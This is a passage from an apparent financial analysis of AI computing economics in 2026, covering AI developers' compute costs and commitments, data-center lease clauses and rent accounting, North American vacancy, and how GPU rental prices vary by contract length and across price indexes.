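Before those adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. In the filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than similar computing under multi-year contracts.

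Anthropic needed those contracts because it usually reserves computing 12 to 18 months ahead. If customers then use more than it expected, it has to find extra capacity at short notice. Its computing costs rose 77% in the third quarter, much faster than revenue, so revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72.

Anthropic's bill rose 77%, but the amount of computing it used may have risen by less. For example, if short-term computing cost twice as much as long-term computing and Anthropic used no short-term computing in the second quarter, the $5.0 billion would have bought only as much as $2.5 billion under long contracts. The quantity of computing would then have risen by about a third. This is only an illustration, because the filing gives neither the price gap nor the hours. In a case like this, an analyst who treats growth in a developer's bill as growth in GPU-hours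 would overestimate how many buildings and chips the developer needs.

Anthropic's computing costs will also become harder to compare over time. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that it used to buy mostly cloud services and recorded their cost as capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and accountants treat those leases more like investments.

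OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Adding the $10.9 billion loss to revenue of about $10 billion gives adjusted costs of about $20.9 billion for the quarter. This total is an upper limit on computing costs because it also includes staff and marketing. The adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, but fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue.

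Annualized revenue, which scales a recent period's sales to a full year, is a less reliable starting point for a forecast. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that OpenAI reported an annualized figure of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $40 billion. A forecast of serving demand based on $70 billion would have been 75% higher than one based on the quarter's actual sales.

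### Why commitments are not the same as demand

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, came to about $895.4 billion in the November filing. That figure includes agreements signed after September and leases that haven't started. Smaller totals from the October version also circulate. Kahn's $475 billion covered only cloud purchases, and adding chip leases raised it to as much as $750 billion. Totals for different companies are comparable only if they cover the same kinds of commitments.

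Delivery dates make the largest difference. Only $69.8 billion of Anthropic's total falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. About $447.5 billion falls due through 2030, and nearly all the rest, about half of the total, falls due from 2031 to 2045. The amount through 2030 averages roughly $105 billion a year, against about $39 billion a year at the third quarter's rate of spending. At $105 billion a year, Anthropic would need revenue of about $180 billion a year to keep earning $1.72 for each dollar of computing, compared with $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has therefore made commitments that depend on growth customers haven't yet agreed to pay for, although the comparison is approximate because payments and accounting costs don't fall in exactly the same periods.

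About $213.8 billion of the total, or 24%, may never be spent because it comes from agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Inter Capital, an investment site, describes Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion. After the initial period, a 90-day exit clause means SpaceX can rely on only about $3.75 billion at any time.

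Commitments overlap along the chain, as revenue does. Suppose a hyperscaler rents the whole example site from the cloud provider for five years and resells it to a developer at the same price. The hyperscaler and the cloud provider each report $6.0 billion of backlog, and the landlord has $2.7 billion of rent due under a 15-year lease. Together they have $14.7 billion of contracted revenue, but the developer will pay only $6.0 billion. This overlap is already large. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted more than $100 billion of neocloud capacity that hyperscalers rented in the six months to March 2026, mostly for five years. Hyperscalers may also use some of that capacity to fulfill their own contracts with AI developers.

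A few buyers account for much of the contracted total, so their forecasting mistakes don't average out. Anthropic alone has commitments to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda. If its sales fell short, all six suppliers would face weaker renewals or requests for new terms at about the same time. An analyst who treats their backlogs as six independent signs of demand is counting one company's sales forecast six times.

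Commitments can also understate demand. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in one quarter, which would have added little to its suppliers' long-term backlog beforehand. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments because those agreements have no fixed dollar amount. Anthropic's own sales are an extreme case, because its $10.8 billion backlog at the end of June was smaller than its revenue in the next three months.

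While a take-or-pay contract lasts, its committed payments set the cloud provider's revenue. After it ends, the developer's need for GPU-hours determines whether the developer renews and how much it will pay. For a five-year contract that starts in 2027, an analyst would therefore use the scheduled payments through 2031 and estimate need with the serving and training formulas from 2032.

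## How to read a data-center lease and the rent it will bring

When a compute contract ends, the AI developer's need for computing affects the cloud provider's revenue almost at once. The landlord's rent depends on the lease, which usually lasts much longer, so an analyst who knows the lease terms can forecast most of the rent without forecasting AI demand. The analyst's main task is to find the clauses that change how much the tenant pays, when it starts paying and which company bears each cost.

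### What the rent buys

Some landlords lease land with a power connection and leave the tenant to build. Others lease a powered shell (a building with electricity but little equipment inside) or a fitted hall with cooling and backup power, ready for servers. The more the landlord builds, the more rent it needs for the same return, which largely explains Nscale's lower rent at Ward County.

Lease labels vary between writers. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (Kohli, Solomakhina and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, uses "powered shell" for a powered building leased without computers. Its cost for "the shell alone", $8 million to $14 million per MW, looks too high for an empty structure and probably includes cooling and electrical equipment. To compare two rents, an analyst needs the list of equipment in each lease.

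The rent clause gives a price per kilowatt per month and a number of kilowatts. At the example site, the tenant pays $150 a month for each kilowatt available to the servers. If the lease instead counted power drawn from the grid, which is 1.4 MW for each MW that reaches the servers, the same $180 million would work out to $107 per kilowatt. The tenant pays for the capacity it reserves, so its rent is the same whether the chips are busy or idle.

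Colocation landlords have traditionally charged a "modified gross" rent plus electricity, and paid property tax, insurance and repairs out of the rent. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays those costs too. Hyperscalers often sign triple-net leases, according to Kohli and colleagues. Colocation companies are starting to use them, according to *State of the Market* (2026), a midyear survey of North America by the property services firm CBRE. The table applies both lease types to the example site and assumes that the triple-net tenant also pays the power company directly.

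| Lease | Rent per kilowatt per month | Landlord's revenue, $ million | NOI, $ million | NOI margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified gross plus electricity | $150 | 240 | 160 | 66.7% |
| Triple-net, same rent | $150 | 180 | 180 | 100% |
| Triple-net, same NOI | $133 | 160 | 160 | 100% |

A landlord that moves its tenants to triple-net leases could therefore report a lower rent per kilowatt and a higher margin with no change in profit. It would also stop bearing increases in operating costs. If the example landlord's $20 million of operating costs rose 10%, its NOI would fall by $2 million under the modified gross lease but would not change under the triple-net lease.

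Leases often cover electricity in a separate clause. Tenants used to pay for the power their servers consumed, but CBRE finds that US leases increasingly require them to pay for a minimum of 60% to 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. If the example tenant used half the power it reserves under a 75% minimum, it would pay $45 million a year instead of $30 million. If the landlord owes its power company a similar minimum, the clause only protects the landlord's NOI. Otherwise, the extra $15 million is profit for the landlord.

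Landlords don't always recover the whole power bill. In the second quarter of 2026, Digital Realty spent $396 million on utilities and billed tenants for $353 million, or 89%. If it kept recovering the same share, a 10% rise in power prices would cost it about $4 million a quarter.

### When rent starts and how a lease can end

A tenant usually starts paying some time after the landlord delivers the space, and delivery can come long after signing. The leases that Digital Realty signed in the second quarter of 2026 were due to start an average of nine months after signing. Tenants that need large blocks wait longer. According to figures from the property services firm JLL in GlobeSt's *North American Data Center Vacancy to Remain Zero for Several Years* (2026), most tenants signing leases around the end of 2025 were taking space due in 2027 or 2028. Gordon Dolven, CBRE's head of data center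 research for the Americas, told Channel Dive (2026) that companies should look for space three years ahead.

Large sites often open in stages, which landlords call a ramp. If the example landlord delivered 25 MW at the start of the year and another 25 MW every three months, it would collect $112.5 million in the first year instead of $180 million. A forecast that counted rent on the full capacity from the opening date would be 60% too high for that year.

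A delay costs the landlord interest as well as rent. Suppose the example building costs $1.4 billion, all borrowed at 6.25%. That was the yield on bonds the developer Meridian Arc sold this year to build a campus in Indiana for the neocloud Fluidstack. If the building opens six months late, the landlord collects $90 million less rent in the planned first year and pays about $44 million more interest. Under the lease, the landlord may also owe the tenant compensation, such as a day of free rent for each day of delay. If the lease still runs for 15 years from the new opening date, the landlord eventually collects the missing rent but does not recover the extra interest.

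Kohli and colleagues warn of a more serious risk, that a delay can let the tenant end the lease and can also cancel a hyperscaler's promise to back a weaker tenant. Landlords now resist such clauses. Peter Bergan, a property lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, told Facilities Dive (2026) that developers will discuss compensation for a missed date but insist to tenants that "you can't terminate." Their lenders don't want to finance a building whose tenant could leave 18 months later.

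Bergan also said that hyperscalers used to have the right to leave early for any reason by paying part of the rent, and that landlords are removing this right as well. That right can matter more than the stated length of the lease, which Bergan said is now 15 years as standard. If the example tenant could leave after five years by paying one more year's rent, and rent rose 3% a year, the landlord could count on about $1.16 billion, just over a third of the $3.35 billion due over 15 years. Meta's Hyperion leases need the same adjustment because Meta can leave every four years.

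A renewal option can limit the landlord's income after the lease ends. If the tenant may renew at market rent, the landlord benefits from any rise in rents during the lease. If the option sets the new rent in advance, the tenant benefits instead and will probably use the option only when market rent is higher than the set rent.

A guarantee from a parent company or a chip maker protects the landlord if the tenant stops paying and makes the building easier to finance, but it adds no revenue while the tenant pays. Landlords can also charge weaker tenants more. According to *AI Data Center Stocks Crater On Nebius Outlook And Nvidia Uncertainty* (Prior, 2026), CoreWeave pays Applied Digital, which builds data centers and leases them to cloud companies, about 10% more per megawatt than hyperscalers do. At the example site, a 10% premium would be $18 million a year.

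### From a signed lease to reported revenue

The earlier comparison of recorded and paid rent treated the example's $180 million as an average. Suppose instead that $180 million is the first year's cash rent and that it rises 3% a year for 15 years. The total is:

180 × (1.03^15 − 1) ÷ 0.03 = $3,348 million

Spread evenly over the lease, the recorded rent is about $223 million a year.

| Year | Cash rent, $ million | Recorded rent, $ million | Recorded minus cash, $ million |
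|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 223 | 43 |
| 5 | 203 | 223 | 21 |
| 8 | 221 | 223 | 2 |
| 9 | 228 | 223 | −5 |
| 15 | 272 | 223 | −49 |
| Total | 3,348 | 3,348 | 0 |

In the first year the landlord records 24% more rent than it receives. Its recorded NOI is $203 million and its cash NOI is $160 million. The difference builds up on the balance sheet as deferred rent, which reaches about $185 million at the end of year 8 and then falls to zero by the end of the lease. If the tenant stopped paying in year 8, the landlord might have to write off income it had already reported.

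The difference between recorded rent and cash rent is much smaller for a landlord with thousands of leases of different ages, because old leases that pay more than their average rent offset new ones that pay less. At Digital Realty, the difference was $27 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 2% of rental revenue, although the company had $792 million of deferred rent on its balance sheet. A young landlord with a few new 15-year leases still mostly records more rent than it collects, so cash rent matters more than recorded rent when an analyst checks whether it can pay its lenders.

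Digital Realty uses "backlog" to mean one year's rent on leases that haven't started, while cloud companies use it to mean all the revenue left in their contracts. Before it starts, the example lease would add $223 million to the first kind of backlog and $3,348 million to the second.

Digital Realty's backlog rose from $1.9 billion in June 2026 to $2.5 billion in September, before subtracting its partners' shares. New leases worth a record $855 million a year caused the increase, according to SmartArena's *Digital Realty v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšil Core FFO na 2,10 USD* (2026). These figures imply that leases worth roughly $250 million a year left the backlog during the quarter, presumably because most of them started. Only the leases that started added to revenue. Two leases with hyperscalers, signed in July, accounted for $410 million of the record, so the quarter isn't good evidence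 of a trend.

Applied Digital instead reports the total value of its signed leases, $36.2 billion, of which an unnamed hyperscaler accounts for $20.2 billion and CoreWeave for $11 billion. If all the leases ran for 15 years, as those two tenants' do, they would average $2.4 billion a year, close to Digital Realty's annualized backlog of $2.5 billion.

Most of that rent is still years away. Applied Digital's minimum lease payments should reach $1.58 billion in its fiscal year 2028, which is 4% of the total and about two-thirds of the yearly average. That year may be below average partly because some buildings haven't opened or are still filling, and partly because some rents start low and rise. Prior reports that the leases have no cancellation clauses, but the company still has to build what it has leased. Its chief executive, Wes Cummins, said in November that it had to finance about 800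 MW over the next 12 months. At the example site's $14 million per MW, that would cost about $11 billion.

Late buildings also delay tenants' revenue. Nebius, which leases some of its data centers, will record some expected revenue in early 2027 rather than late 2026 because other companies' sites are behind schedule. Bank of America pointed out that Nebius's forecast implied lower revenue in the fourth quarter than in the third. The delays explain only part of that drop, because third-quarter revenue of $981 million included $325 million of one-time partnership payments. Neither the delays nor the absence of those payments in the fourth quarter is evidence of weak demand for GPUs.

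A landlord's total revenue can grow faster than its rent. Digital Realty's revenue rose 29% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, but half of the increase was fee income, mostly a share of the profit on three joint-venture data centers. Rental revenue rose 14%. Net operating income (NOI), the revenue from its buildings minus utilities, property operations, tax and insurance, rose 16% to about $927 million and is a better starting point for a forecast than total revenue.

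### Yield on cost

To judge whether the rent justifies the building, landlords divide a year's NOI by the amount they spent:

yield on cost = NOI ÷ total cost of the project

The example landlord earns $160 million on a $1.4 billion building, a yield of 11.4%. The cost per megawatt is within the $14 million to $16 million that CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) gives for the most demanding buildings. Using recorded rent instead of cash rent would raise the yield to 14.5%, so an analyst needs to know which rent a landlord used.

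Digital Realty expects its new buildings to yield more than 10% on average once they are stabilized, meaning leased and producing their normal income. The example is therefore plausible, though a little generous if its landlord also has to pay for expensive land.

Buyers of finished buildings accept lower returns. Digital Realty bought a 64% stake in three fully leased data centers in Northern Virginia in 2026, at a price that valued all 288 MW at $7.8 billion. It expects their annual NOI, once stabilized, to be more than 6.5% of that value, a ratio investors call the capitalization rate, or cap rate. This implies NOI of at least $507 million a year, or about $147 per kilowatt per month, compared with $133 at the example site.

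At a cap rate of 6.5%, the example building would be worth about $2.46 billion, roughly $1.06 billion more than it cost. The landlord earns that gain by finding power, building on time and signing a tenant. An investor who buys the building for $2.46 billion has much less protection than the landlord had against a fall in rent at renewal.

Higher interest rates can reduce the gain without changing the rent. The yield on 10-year US government bonds rose from 4.19% on January 2 to 5.29% on September 30 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Rate Hike Lands Where the Lease and the Loan Disagree*). If buyers then wanted a cap rate of 7.5%, the example building would be worth $2.13 billion. A landlord that had to refinance would also pay more interest, while its rent kept rising by only 3% a year. Digital Realty raised its forecast for the cost of new long-term debt from 4.0–4.5% in April to 4.5–5.5%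 in July.

### Vacancy and new supply in 2026

The rent on a new lease depends heavily on how much other space is available to the tenant. CBRE put vacancy in the eight largest North American markets at 1.4% in the first half of 2026, even though supply had grown 33.7% in a year to 10,903 MW. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) gives the figures by market.

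| Market | Total space, MW | Vacant, MW | Vacant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Virginia | 4,496.5 | 10.8 | 0.2% |
| Atlanta | 1,803.2 | 29.5 | 1.6% |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | 1,432.8 | 39.6 | 2.8% |
| Phoenix | 1,069.2 | 12.1 | 1.1% |
| Chicago | 910.6 | 20.0 | 2.2% |
| Silicon Valley | 509.2 | 21.2 | 4.2% |
| Hillsboro, Oregon | 491.4 | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| New York area | 190.0 | 13.7 | 7.2% |

All eight together had 148 MW vacant, and none had half of the 100 MW that the example tenant needs. A tenant of that size has to lease a building before the landlord finishes it, so vacancy is a poor guide to the next few years. Vacancy also measures only whether space is leased, so a leased share of 98.6% doesn't show that the tenants' chips are busy.

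The share of new space already leased gives an earlier signal, since a fall in it would be a sign of higher vacancy a year or more before that vacancy appeared. Landlords had 7,481 MW under construction in those markets, 43% more than a year earlier, and had already leased 80.4% of it, up from 74.3%. The remainder was less than 1,500 MW, or about six months of demand at the current pace. If landlords finished all of it without finding tenants and nothing else changed, vacancy would rise to about 9%.

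JLL's figures suggest even less spare space. Of more than 35 GW under construction across North America at the end of 2025, tenants had leased about 60% and hyperscalers were building the other 40% for themselves, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2026). JLL's count covers a much wider area than CBRE's and includes buildings that will never be for rent. The firms' demand figures differ far more. For the first half of 2026, JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026) reports 25 GW of absorption (newly occupied or committed space), while CBRE reports about 1.5 GW. A forecast should therefore take supply and demand from the same firm.

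Scarcity is raising rents, but the increases vary by block size and market. In the first half of 2026, average asking rents rose 4.3% for blocks of 250 to 500 kilowatts, 8.3% for blocks of 3 to 10 MW and 6.7% for blocks above 10 MW. Above 10 MW, they rose 14.5% in Atlanta but only 1.5% in Northern Virginia, where vacancy was 0.2%. CBRE attributes the small rises in the tightest markets to a lack of deals, so asking rents are a poor guide to the market where landlords have nothing to lease.

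### Small contracts, large leases and renewals

Landlords charge much more per kilowatt for small colocation contracts, from a few racks to about a megawatt, than for large leases to a single tenant. Digital Realty signs both kinds, and its new leases in the second quarter of 2026 show the difference.

| Digital Realty's share of new leases | Up to 1 MW | Above 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, MW | 26.1 | 52.9 |
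| Rent per year, $ million | 87.8 | 99.8 |
| Rent per kilowatt per month | $280 | $157 |

Small customers took a third of the capacity and will pay nearly half of the rent. The landlord also does more work for that money, finding many customers, fitting them into shared halls and replacing the ones that leave. Asking rents for small blocks can be well above the example site's $150. In Chicago, they were $200 to $230 for 250 to 500 kilowatts in early 2026, according to CBRE (2026), so a quoted market rent is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the block.

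Both rents in the table are averages over the lease, like the $223 million in the example. The example tenant pays an average of $186 per kilowatt, 18% above Digital Realty's average for large leases. Its first-year rent of $150 is 4% below that same average. Comparing one landlord's first-year cash rent with another's average rent can therefore produce an error of this size, even when both figures are correct.

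Colocation customers also pay connection fees. A cross-connect is a cable that links one customer's equipment to another's, or to a network or cloud company, at the same site. Digital Realty had more than 231,000 of them in the third quarter of 2025, according to Converge Digest (2025), and reported $120 million of revenue from "interconnection and other". The average was at most about $174 per connection per month. By the second quarter of 2026 this revenue was $130 million, equal to 11% of rental revenue. Customers have a reason to stay because they would have to rebuild their connections if they moved. The sole tenant of a remote building for AI training would have much less to rebuild.

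The renewal spread is the percentage change in rent when an expiring lease is renewed. Digital Realty's cash renewal spread was 8.0% in the third quarter of 2025, 6.1% in the fourth, 5.0% in the first quarter of 2026 and 25.4% in the second. Converge Digest's *Digital Realty Highlights Record 0-1 MW Interconnection Bookings in 4Q25* reported the fourth-quarter figure. The jump to 25.4% is more likely to come from the mix of leases renewed that quarter than from a sudden rise in market rents.

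Digital Realty told investors in October 2025 that rent increases on renewals below 1 MW were steady at 4.2% to 4.3%, according to a Chinese summary of the call (Digital Realty, 2025). Global Data Center Hub reports that the company has since renewed large leases at rents 66.7% higher. At those rates, the overall increase would reach 25.4% if large leases made up about a third of the expiring rent. The company raised its full-year 2026 forecast to only 9%–11%, which suggests that it did not expect the second quarter's mix of large and small leases to last. More large increases may follow, because the large leases that expire each year until 2029 have successively lower rents, while new leases cost much more.

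A cash spread compares the last rent under the old lease with the first rent under the new one, while a GAAP spread compares the average rents over the two leases. Suppose the example tenant renews for five years at its final rent of $272 million, again rising 3% a year. The cash spread is zero, but the GAAP spread is about 30% because the average rent rises from $223 million to $289 million. Digital Realty's GAAP spread in the second quarter of 2026 was 32.0%, but its cash spread is the better guide to how much more its tenants will pay when they renew.

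The colocation company Equinix (2026) reported "strengthening pricing" in the third quarter and a record $533 million of annualized gross bookings, up 35% from a year earlier. Gross bookings count new business before subtracting business lost when customers leave, so they can't be added directly to revenue. The pricing comment suggests that colocation rents are rising but doesn't include a rate to use for renewals.

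### Why existing rent moves so little

If demand for AI computing falls and market rents drop 20% during the example lease's first year, the tenant still owes $185.4 million in the second year, 3% more than in the first. The tenant may use less electricity, which would reduce the landlord's revenue from power reimbursements but not its NOI. The landlord loses rent only if the tenant exercises a right to leave, stops paying or reaches the end of the lease.

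A change in market rents affects a landlord with many leases through the ones that expire. If one-fifteenth of its rent expires each year, a 20% fall in market rents takes 1.3% off the next year's total, assuming the expiring leases were at market rent and all the tenants stay. Increases of 3% on the other leases add 2.8%, so total rent rises 1.5%. If a third of the rent expired each year, as it might at a colocation provider with short contracts, the total would fall 4.7%, even with the same 3% increases on the other leases.

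Long leases limit the landlord's gains in the same way. JLL estimates that rents have risen nearly 70% since 2020. A tenant that signed in 2020 with 3% yearly increases would now pay about 19% more than at the start, or roughly 30% less than the market rent. The landlord could not raise the rent by the 42% needed to reach the market rate until the lease ended.

Even a record round of renewals therefore adds little revenue at first. Digital Realty's renewals in the second quarter of 2026 were worth $262 million a year. If that figure is the new rent, the 25.4% increase added about $53 million a year, or 1.2% of the company's annual rental revenue. Leases it had signed but not started were worth far more, equal to about 30% of the revenue its data centers were already earning, according to Digital Realty (2026).

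A change in AI demand affects landlords mainly through space they have not yet leased. If the example landlord built its $1.4 billion site before finding a tenant, each empty month would cost it $15 million in rent. It would also have to accept the market rent when it signed a lease. At $120 per kilowatt instead of $150, its first-year yield on cost would fall from 11.4% to 8.9%. An analyst can estimate this exposure by multiplying a landlord's unleased capacity under construction by the expected rent, then comparing the result with the rent from its signed leases.

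## How to price rented computing by contract length

A cloud provider that leases a building earns revenue from compute contracts, whose prices vary widely. In late 2026, customers that committed for a few months paid about four times as much per megawatt as Microsoft pays the neocloud IREN under a five-year contract. To price a contract, an analyst therefore needs to know how long the customer must keep paying.

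### Who carries the risk

A customer that rents on demand can start and stop at any time and pays the current rate. Interruptible rental is cheaper because the provider can take the chips back at short notice. Cloud companies often call interruptible rental "spot," although traders use "spot price" to mean the current price of anything available immediately.

A reservation gives the customer a fixed block of chips for a set period at a price agreed in advance. A multi-year take-or-pay contract is a larger and longer reservation negotiated as a single deal. The customer often pays part of the price before the chips are running. The provider normally credits this prepayment against later bills, so it receives cash earlier but earns no extra revenue.

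| Contract | Who pays when chips are idle | Who loses if market prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand | Provider | Provider, almost at once |
| Interruptible | Provider | Provider, almost at once |
| Reserved | Customer, until the end date | Customer, until the end date |
| Multi-year take-or-pay with prepayment | Customer, for years | Customer, for years |

If market prices rise, an on-demand provider earns more, while a customer with a fixed price saves money. When a fixed contract ends, the provider bears both risks again.

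The risk of idle chips alone justifies a higher on-demand price. If on-demand customers at the example site paid for only 80% of the hours, the provider would have to charge $3.43 per GPU-hour to match the revenue from a take-or-pay contract at $2.74.

Published hourly rates mostly describe the market for small customers. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, surveyed ten cloud providers and found that billing in small increments, such as by the second, is concentrated in flexible services that customers set up themselves. Large AI developers negotiate a price for the whole deal, and the researchers argue that these developers would not buy more in response to a small price cut.

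A contract's stated length can also overstate how long the customer must pay. SpaceX's contracts with Google and Anthropic run into 2029, but both have a 90-day exit, so they are closer to contracts of about six months. Microsoft's general purchasing terms let it cancel an order without giving a reason, but its agreement with IREN removes that right, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

Some commitments split the risks differently. NVIDIA had promised $36 billion to cloud companies by July 2026, under terms that let those companies stop supplying NVIDIA and sell to someone else at a higher price. NVIDIA therefore carries the risk of weak demand, while the cloud companies benefit if prices rise.

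### How price changes with length

Cape Fear Advisors collected prices from company disclosures, mostly quoted per MW of server power. The third column of the table converts them to prices per GPU-hour, using the example site's 500 GPUs per MW, or 4.38 million GPU-hours per MW each year.

| How long the customer must pay | $ million per MW-year | $ per GPU-hour at 500 GPUs per MW | Where the price comes from |
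|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | about 40 | about 9.13 | CoreWeave's September 2026 investor presentation |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | 22 to 50 | 5.02 to 11.42 | HSBC's estimate for SpaceX's contracts |
| 3 years | more than 20 | more than 4.57 | IREN's August 2026 results release |
| 5 years or more | 9.7 to 18.7 | 2.21 to 4.27 | Contract values divided by capacity |

The five-year prices are the easiest to check. Microsoft agreed to pay IREN about $9.7 billion over five years for 200 MW, or $9.7 million per MW-year. NVIDIA's contract with IREN is worth about $3.4 billion over five years for roughly 60 MW of grid power, or $11.4 million per MW-year. IREN draws 1.6 MW from the grid for each MW that reaches the servers, so NVIDIA's price on the same basis as Microsoft's is about $18.2 million per MW-year.

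NVIDIA also received rights, worth $793.4 million, over up to 30 million IREN shares in a deal that IREN's filing links to chip supply. Treating the full value of those rights as a discount would lower the price to about $14 million.

The filed contracts also support the SpaceX estimate. Cape Fear Advisors calculates from them that Anthropic pays about $5.27 per GPU-hour and Google about $11.46. At 500 GPUs per MW, those prices come to $23 million and $50 million per MW-year, close to HSBC's range. The two contracts have the same exit terms, so something else, such as the age of the chips, must explain the price difference.

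The other two prices are harder to check because CoreWeave and IREN give a rate without the contracts behind it. Both rates come from investor material that the companies furnished to the SEC, which carries less legal liability than a formal filing. CoreWeave's whole business earned about $8.2 million per MW, annualized, in the second quarter of 2026, so contracts at $40 million per MW can't have been a large part of the business by then.

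Company disclosures support the pattern of lower prices for longer contracts, but contract length explains only part of the price differences. IREN's two five-year contracts differ in price by almost a factor of two, while NVIDIA's five-year price is within about 10% of the lowest price IREN gives for its recent three-year deals. The contracts also differ in date, chips and the customer's credit. IREN announced the Microsoft contract in November 2025, and CoreWeave told investors that its prices rose about 25% across its chip types in July 2026 alone. Anthropic's statement that short-term computing costs "significantly more" than multi-year computing is better evidence for the effect of length because it compares similar computing.

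Hyperscalers earn more per megawatt than they pay neoclouds. HSBC estimates that they take in $17 million to $18 million per megawatt per year, compared with the $9.7 million that Microsoft pays IREN. HSBC attributes the difference to shorter contracts, many smaller customers and a wider range of cloud services. A hyperscaler's average revenue per megawatt is therefore a poor guide to what its neocloud suppliers will earn.

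### Why sellers accept less for longer terms

The table applies three prices to the example site, using $12 million per MW for the five-year contract as before.

| Contract for 100 MW | Revenue per year, $ million | Total the customer must pay, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months at $40 million per MW-year | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 years at $20 million per MW-year | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 years at $12 million per MW-year | 1,200 | 6,000 |

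The three-year contract guarantees as much revenue as the five-year one and leaves the provider two more years to rent out the chips. A provider that sold the six-month contract would need another $4.0 billion over the following four and a half years to match them, an average of about $2.03 per GPU-hour, which is 78% below its starting price. A provider with all three offers would choose five years only if it expected prices to fall very steeply or needed the longer contract for another reason, such as borrowing.

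Lenders favor contracted revenue. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the amount they will lend to CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale depends on it. The loan terms also stop these companies from selling their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, so a provider without customers can't easily raise cash from idle equipment.

A strong customer on a long contract also lowers the interest rate. IREN pays just over 7%, including fees, on the $3.6 billion it borrowed for the Microsoft contract, and 9% on the $2.4 billion it borrowed for customers with weaker credit. On the example site's $3.6 billion of equipment, the lower rate would save about $68 million in the first year, or 16 cents per GPU-hour. Cheaper debt explains only a small part of the price gap, though being able to borrow at all may matter more.

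Prepayments don't explain the price gap at IREN either. Its recent customers pay higher prices than Microsoft and also prepaid more of the cost of their GPUs, 45% to 55% compared with about a third.

The high short-term prices may not have been available for a 100 MW site. For most of 2026, few customers signed contracts of less than three years, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the chip rental market. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (华尔街见闻, 2026) relays the firm's explanation that AI labs and hyperscalers found it easier to raise money and took almost all new capacity on five-year take-or-pay terms. The few remaining short-term deals gave a distorted price.

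Microsoft's five-year payments to IREN total about $48 million per MW, compared with $43 million to $45 million per MW to build the data center and buy the GPUs. After power, staff and interest, IREN may need to rent out the site again to make a profit. The building will outlast the first contract, so IREN doesn't have to recover the building's whole cost in five years.

Longer contracts aren't always cheaper. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current on-demand price to be sure of getting chips later. CoreWeave also renewed contracts for some A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, for three years on terms it said were typical of one-year contracts.

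### Why four indexes give four prices

For shorter rentals, analysts often rely on price indexes. In early December 2026, four indexes listed different prices for an hour on a B200, an NVIDIA Blackwell chip.

| Index | B200 price per GPU-hour | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn | $8.92 | Actual rental deals |
| Platts | $8.24 | Daily assessment of US prices |
| Silicon Data | $7.21 | On-demand rentals |
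| SemiAnalysis | $6.62 | Weighted average across hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces |

The highest price is 35% above the lowest. If the example site rented out every available hour, its annual revenue would be $3.9 billion at Ornn's price and $2.9 billion at SemiAnalysis's.

Platts, the commodity-price business of S&P Global, launched its assessments of GPU computing prices on December 1. It publishes 16 a day, covering on-demand and interruptible rentals of four NVIDIA chips, each priced per GPU-hour and per million output tokens (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). The $8.24 is probably an on-demand price. An analyst who compared it with an index that includes interruptible rentals could mistake the difference in service for a fall in market prices.

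The SemiAnalysis figure is probably lower partly because it relies on advertised prices. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an average of prices collected online, with surveys of actual contracts added only for the H100, the generation before Blackwell. Hyperscalers can be slow to change their advertised prices. TrendForce noted that in 2025 they left their rates largely unchanged while smaller providers cut theirs. If they were equally slow to raise prices in 2026, an index that includes them would lag behind actual deals. The market rent for a B200 rose 48% in the three months to late November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

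Advertised prices can be higher or lower than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of neocloud deals put the H100 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53. When chips are scarce, a provider may advertise a low price but have nothing to rent at it, while customers pay more elsewhere. An analyst therefore can't turn an advertised price into a deal price by taking off a standard discount.

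Mixing indexes can hide the price difference between chips. The market price of an H200, which is older than the B200, was $6.53 in late November, only nine cents below SemiAnalysis' December figure for the B200. An analyst who compared these prices would conclude that customers pay almost nothing extra for the newer chip. It is safer to follow one index over time and to compare chips only within the same index.

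SemiAnalysis also surveys neoclouds and their customers for its clients, covering on-demand rentals and contracts from one month to five years (*The Great GPU Shortage*). For valuing a reservation, a survey price for a contract of the same length is more useful than the public composite.

### What the forward curve got wrong

A forward curve gives the prices that people in the market expect, or would agree to today, for future dates. In November 2025, Silicon Data's curve implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 a year later, but the actual price was $7.21, 84% higher. A provider that planned to rent out the example site on demand would have forecast $1.7 billion of revenue for a year using the curve's price, instead of the $3.2 billion it would earn at the actual price.

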